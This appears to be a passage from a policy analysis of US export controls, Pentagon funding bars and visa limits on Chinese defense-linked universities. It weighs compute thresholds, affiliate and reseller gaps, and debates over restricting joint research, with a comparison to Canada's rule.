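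BIS moved to restrict remote access on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s.

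A university that rented eight H200s would use about 1 percent of that amount. The rule could still affect the university, because the threshold appears to count all of a data center's Chinese customers together. But a small data center, or a large one with few Chinese customers, could rent Beihang a server without exceeding the threshold.

### Whether a few chips matter

In response to these findings, an Nvidia spokesperson told Bloomberg it would be "silly" to think the Chinese military would rely on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs," and said China had millions of domestic chips to spare. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, said an eight-chip server is on the scale of a research laboratory and far smaller than what companies use to train the most advanced models. But he said it was enough to adapt a leading Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, for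 autonomous weapons or cyber operations. He added that H200s would do this work much faster than domestic chips.

The server at Harbin Institute of Technology shows why both can be right. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second (312 teraflops). In practice a training run might use 40 percent of that, so eight chips would manage about 10^15 operations a second:

8 × 312 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 10^15

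Training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, trained on a trillion tokens would need:

6 × 7 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 4.2 × 10^22 operations

At 10^15 operations a second, that would take 42 million seconds, or about 16 months. Beihang's four A100s would need nearly three years. All 56 chips in the C4ADS count would take about ten weeks if they were A100s working together in one building, but they are of several types and belong to different institutions.

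Adapting an existing model takes much less computation. By this arithmetic, the Harbin server could fine-tune the same 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of specialized text in about 70 minutes. It could train a new model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens in about a day and a half. Many models for recognizing objects in drone footage or controlling a vehicle are even smaller. Larger open-weight models may need more memory than eight A100s have, so Deng's claim is stronger for an H200 server, which has more memory.

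Nvidia is therefore right that these purchases could not support a national program to build frontier models, but a weapons laboratory may need only one server for a project. The company's point about domestic chips is more relevant to that concern, because a laboratory that can use a Chinese processor loses only time and convenience when it cannot get an American one. Still, the universities keep asking for Nvidia products despite official pressure to buy Chinese, which suggests that domestic chips are a poor substitute for some of their work.

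### Affiliates and resellers

A university can also buy through an organization that is not on the list. In 2018 Beihang and the city government of Ningbo set up the Ningbo Institute of Technology, an aerospace research institute that was legally separate from the university. Beihang and the institute held 140 joint patents by the end of 2022, and their researchers wrote a paper together on air-to-air missiles. Kharon, a sanctions-research company, explained that because the institute was not on the Entity List, its suppliers did not face the restrictions that applied to Beihang.

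The institute seems to have understood that this might not last. In a 2020 tender it warned suppliers that it "could be added" to the list. From 2021 to 2023 it bought American circuit-board design and simulation software through the developer's Chinese partner, a fatigue-testing machine that an American multinational had made in Britain, and instruments from Denmark, Germany and Switzerland.

In March 2023 BIS added ten research institutes affiliated with Beihang, including one in Ningbo that had opened five years earlier. The notice called it the "Ningbo Innovation Institute," a direct translation from Chinese, and left out the official English name that the institute uses on its own documents. A supplier that searched for the official name could have missed the listing.

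The sales before March 2023 may have been legal. BIS warns that dealing with a listed entity's agent, front or shell company probably breaks the rules, but an institute with its own laboratories and staff is more than a front. To show a violation, officials would need evidence that a particular purchase was for Beihang.

The 2025 Affiliates Rule, which covers companies at least half owned by listed entities, would close part of this gap. It counts indirect ownership and adds together the shares of different listed entities, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). BIS suspended the rule as part of a trade deal with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027. As of December 2026, a Beihang subsidiary that is not itself listed can therefore still buy many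 American goods that Beihang cannot.

Even if the rule were in force, it would not cover a joint venture with a city government if the university owned less than half, or independent resellers, since no listed entity owns them. Sales to a listed university through a reseller already need a license, but the manufacturer has to find out who the real customer is. For this reason, C4ADS recommended stricter checks on middlemen after finding that regional resellers with no established authorization to sell Nvidia products often handled the universities' orders.

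## Whether to restrict joint research as well as exports

The Entity List restricts what Americans can send to the Seven Sons but mostly leaves Americans free to do research with them. Other US measures restrict who can enter the country and which research the government will pay for. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has gone furthest, with a 2026 funding policy that rules out research with any institution on the Entity List. American universities support some of these limits and oppose others. Much of the dispute is about how many Chinese institutions and how much American research the limits should cover.

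### What a laboratory can do with Beihang

Section 734.8 of the EAR excludes technology and software that result from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines fundamental research as science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the work qualifies even if no journal accepts the paper. BIS also states that the Entity List's license requirements cannot apply to a collaboration that stays within these limits.

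The exclusion covers research results, but not the equipment and technology used in the research. Suppose an American university laboratory wants to study airflow over a wing with a group at Beihang. The Americans will run simulations, the Beihang group will run wind tunnel tests, and they will publish everything. They can exchange results and drafts and write the paper together without a license.

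The Americans need a license to mail Beihang a pressure sensor for the wind tunnel, even if the sensor is an ordinary EAR99 product. They also need one to send unpublished design data from an earlier confidential project, because the exclusion does not cover controlled technology that a laboratory releases to do the research.

A corporate sponsor may check a draft for patentable ideas, as long as the check delays publication only temporarily. But if the sponsor persuades the laboratory to keep a new calibration method secret, the method becomes subject to the EAR. The laboratory would then need a license to email it to Beihang, and BIS would normally refuse.

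These distinctions are hard to maintain in a collaboration, where a student can break the law by sending the wrong file. After BIS listed the University of Science and Technology of China in 2024, George Mason University's *Additional Restrictions Placed on Universities in China* warned researchers of a high risk of "inadvertent, unauthorized transfer." A cautious university may therefore discourage lawful projects.

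### Limits on people and money

President Trump's visa proclamation of May 2020 bars Chinese citizens from entering the United States for graduate study or research if they have past or present ties, such as study, employment or funding, to an institution that supports military-civil fusion. A bachelor's degree from Beihang could therefore exclude someone who now works at a civilian university. Undergraduates are exempt, and so are people in fields that officials consider irrelevant to military-civil fusion. The proclamation lists no institutions, so applicants may not know whether theirs counts. Analysts at CSET estimated in 2021 that it could keep 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese students a year out of American graduate programs.

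The Section 1286 list affects research funding. According to Kharon, it initially focused on the Seven Sons and similar defense institutions, and all seven are still on it. UC Irvine's *Institutions added to the 1286 list* (2025) includes Chongqing University and Dalian University of Technology among the June 2025 additions. In July 2026 the Pentagon added Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Shandong universities, which brought the list to 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. Frontado's *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities* (2026) counts 88 in mainland China and notes that the Pentagon had not detailed its evidence against individual institutions.

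Congress barred the Pentagon from giving a university money specifically for fundamental research with an institution on the list, though the Pentagon can grant waivers. Pentagon documents date the bar from fiscal 2026, but AAU's *FY25 NDAA Research Security Provisions* (2024) describes it as part of the fiscal 2025 defense act.

The Pentagon's policy is broader than the law. Department of War (2026) guidance for officials who review research proposals applies the bar to thirteen government lists, including the Entity List, and also forbids using equipment from a listed institution. The new rules were due to take effect within 60 days of their release on March 9, 2026, according to Northwestern University's *Department of War Issues Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research*.

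If the Air Force funded the wing project, the laboratory would have to leave Beihang out unless it obtained a waiver. It could not use Beihang's wind tunnel either. The Pentagon's bar would not apply if a private foundation funded the project.

Under the Pentagon guidance, co-authorship alone is not a sufficient reason to deny funding, so an earlier paper with a Beihang professor would not by itself disqualify the laboratory. If a key researcher has published with someone at a listed institution within the past five years, officials require steps, chosen case by case, to reduce the risk. They use the lists in force at the time of the review, so a 2023 paper with a Fudan chemist can trigger such steps now, even though Fudan was added to the list three years later.

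In the summer of 2026 the Department of War ordered 30 American universities to audit their foreign ties and report by August 31. Universities that did not comply risked losing federal funding, according to *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026). In October the department announced that all 30 had dealt with their ties to listed institutions. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reports more than 80 termination-related actions. Some were precautionary and involved institutions not on the list.

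#### A longer list

John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, urged the Pentagon in a letter announced on October 14, 2026, to add 58 universities, 62 laboratories and 14 institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to its list, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Calls for Pentagon to Update Its List of PLA-Linked Institutions* (2026). If none of them is already listed, the list would grow from 130 entries to 264. He also wanted Pentagon-funded research to exclude anyone with money from the China Scholarship Council, a government body that funds study abroad.

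Moolenaar's grounds for adding universities include joint administration or support by SASTIND, but such support is a poor guide to how much military work a university does. He also cited documented military research and procurement. Where he has such records, they make a much better case for listing a university than a SASTIND agreement does.

#### Where the legislation stands

Congress has so far declined to extend the funding bar to every federal agency. In 2025 the House included the SAFE Research Act in its version of the annual defense bill. The act would have stopped all federal research agencies from funding scientists who collaborate with "foreign adversaries." The University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025) explains that collaboration would have included study abroad programs and conference participation, and that penalties would have reached back five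 years.

Congress dropped the act from the final bill in December 2025. According to *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science* (McKenzie, 2025), Congress also dropped a Senate proposal to bar universities with Pentagon research funding from signing contracts with certain countries, but extended the existing funding bar for a year. In March 2025, the House voted 241 to 169 to pass the DETERRENT Act, a separate bill on foreign gifts to universities. The Senate had not acted on it when the Select Committee on the CCP urged senators to pass it later that year.

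*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill for fiscal 2027 by mid-October 2026. The Senate bill, as listed by Bill Sponsor, would extend the funding bar again. If Congress let the bar lapse, the Pentagon's own policy would still apply because it is not limited to one year's funds.

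### What joint papers prove

The Select Committee's main evidence is its count of about 1,400 papers from Pentagon-funded research with Chinese co-authors, published between June 2023 and June 2025. The Select Committee on the CCP's *ICYMI New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations* reports that more than 700 of them involved partners in China's defense research and industrial base. That category is much wider than the Seven Sons.

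Such counts rely on the employers and funders that authors name in their papers. They are good evidence that Pentagon-funded Americans kept working with Chinese defense institutions years after the 2020 listings. They do not show that the Chinese partner received any of the money, learned anything beyond the published results, or used the work in a weapon. A paper with thirty authors counts the same as one with two, even if the Chinese and American authors barely dealt with each other.

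The better argument for restricting joint research concerns what a partner learns while doing it, since anyone in the PLA can read a published paper, whoever wrote it. After a year of work with an American group, a Beihang doctoral student may know which methods failed and how to run a difficult experiment, and much of that never gets into print. This concern is serious in a field such as hypersonic flight, where practical skill matters and results can be applied to weapons with little further work, but much smaller in pure mathematics. The Americans learn from the student too, so which side gains more depends on which side knows more.

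Closer study of individual projects could show who gained what. In a December 9 memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael ordered damage assessments of selected cases from the committee's reports. Investigators can ask the American scientists what they shared and check their files, which is impossible with a database of papers.

### What the universities object to

The main American university associations accept some limits on collaboration. The Association of American Universities (AAU) supported renewing the Section 1286 funding bar because it lets the Pentagon assess each project, and so did the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities (APLU). The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) also supported it, partly because universities already consult the list regularly.

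University groups opposed the SAFE Research Act as far too broad. Agarwal's *House Passes FY26 NDAA* relays AAU's argument that the act would have forced universities to "terminate all engagements with numerous international universities" to keep federal money. In a letter to Congress, AAU and APLU called the five-year lookback "virtually impossible to implement" and said federal agencies were losing the staff who handle research security. That staffing complaint also weakens the universities' case for assessing each project individually, since this takes officials more time than applying a flat ban.

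Scientific publishers objected that the act would damage the open exchange of knowledge. STM and AAP (2025), two publishers' associations, argued that restricting international collaboration would undermine American security as well as prosperity. One reason is that Americans learn what Chinese laboratories can do by working with them. Americans can still read Chinese papers after a collaboration ends, but they lose access to the kind of unpublished knowledge that supporters of restrictions worry about sharing.

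The visa proclamation has a different drawback. A student it turns away may go to Britain or stay at Beihang, and the United States then gets no benefit from the student's work. Supporters can reply that some of these students would have taken their American training back to weapons laboratories. That argument has some force for PhD graduates of the Seven Sons, since Joske estimates that as many as half of them go into defense work, but it has less for someone who left Beihang after a bachelor's degree.

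#### Whether the lists are too broad

Critics see the addition of Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong as a turn against Chinese science in general. Fred Teng, president of the America China Public Affairs Institute, asked whether Washington wanted to prevent military uses, slow Chinese science or simply reduce contact. His remark appeared in *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. In the same article, Denis Simon of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favors military restraint, said the listings could cut Americans off from some of the world's most productive scientific institutions.

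If the aim is to prevent military uses, there is a reasonable case for listing Shanghai Jiao Tong. Kharon found that a national laboratory in its materials school worked on hypersonic weapons while keeping research ties with American universities and companies. The university's PLA contracts in CSET's data also support listing it. The evidence against Fudan is less direct. It mostly concerns chip research and the university's links to Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, which BIS put on the Entity List in September 2025.

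Neither case bears much on a cancer study with a Fudan hospital, however. The Pentagon's bar would cover that study if it were part of a Pentagon-funded project. The precautionary terminations at the 30 audited universities suggest that some universities will also give up partners that no rule requires them to drop. Universities that expect restrictions to broaden have a reason to end partnerships early. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, told Kharon that the government tends to start with easily defended targets and then broaden its restrictions.

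### Separating the listings from everything else

A drop in joint papers after 2020 would not show that the Entity List caused it. BIS listed five of the seven universities between June and December of that year, when the pandemic had closed borders and laboratories. The visa proclamation took effect four days before the two Harbin universities joined the list. The Justice Department was also prosecuting academics over their ties to China under its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022.

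A researcher could compare the five universities with similar Chinese engineering schools that BIS had not listed. This would account for much of the effect of the pandemic and US-China tension, which affected both groups, but not for the visa rule, which affected the Seven Sons more.

Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical would make a useful second comparison. They had been on the Entity List since 2001, but the visa rule was as new for them as for the other five. If the newly listed universities lost American co-authors faster than these two, the listings would be a likely cause. With only seven universities, though, the end of one large partnership could change the result.

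The counts people cite cannot settle whether to restrict joint research as well as exports. Hoover's 250 collaborations and the Select Committee's 1,400 papers cover different partners and periods, and neither count has a comparison group. Total output and citations would be even harder to interpret, because a university that loses American partners can replace them with Chinese or European ones.

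### Canada's narrower rule

Canada considers both the research field and the institution. Its federal research funders refuse a grant if the project would advance a sensitive technology and any researcher working on it is affiliated with or supported by a listed institution. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Named Research Organizations* (2024) says that the list of technologies and the list of institutions "only operate in conjunction." The January 2024 list of institutions included all of the Seven Sons but not Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong or Shandong.

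Under this rule, a Canadian historian could get a grant for a project with a Beihang colleague. The wing project would probably not get one, because aerodynamics has obvious military uses. Canada therefore avoids one of the main objections to blanket restrictions without investigating each professor. Its funders still have to decide which fields are sensitive, and a project in materials or computing can start out harmless and become useful for weapons later.

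The Pentagon would gain less from copying the rule than it might seem. Canada applies it to funders that cover health, the social sciences and the humanities, where many projects involve no sensitive technology. The Pentagon mostly pays for research that might help the armed forces, so a larger share of its projects would fall in sensitive fields. The rule would make more difference in a law like the SAFE Research Act, which would have applied to every federal research agency.
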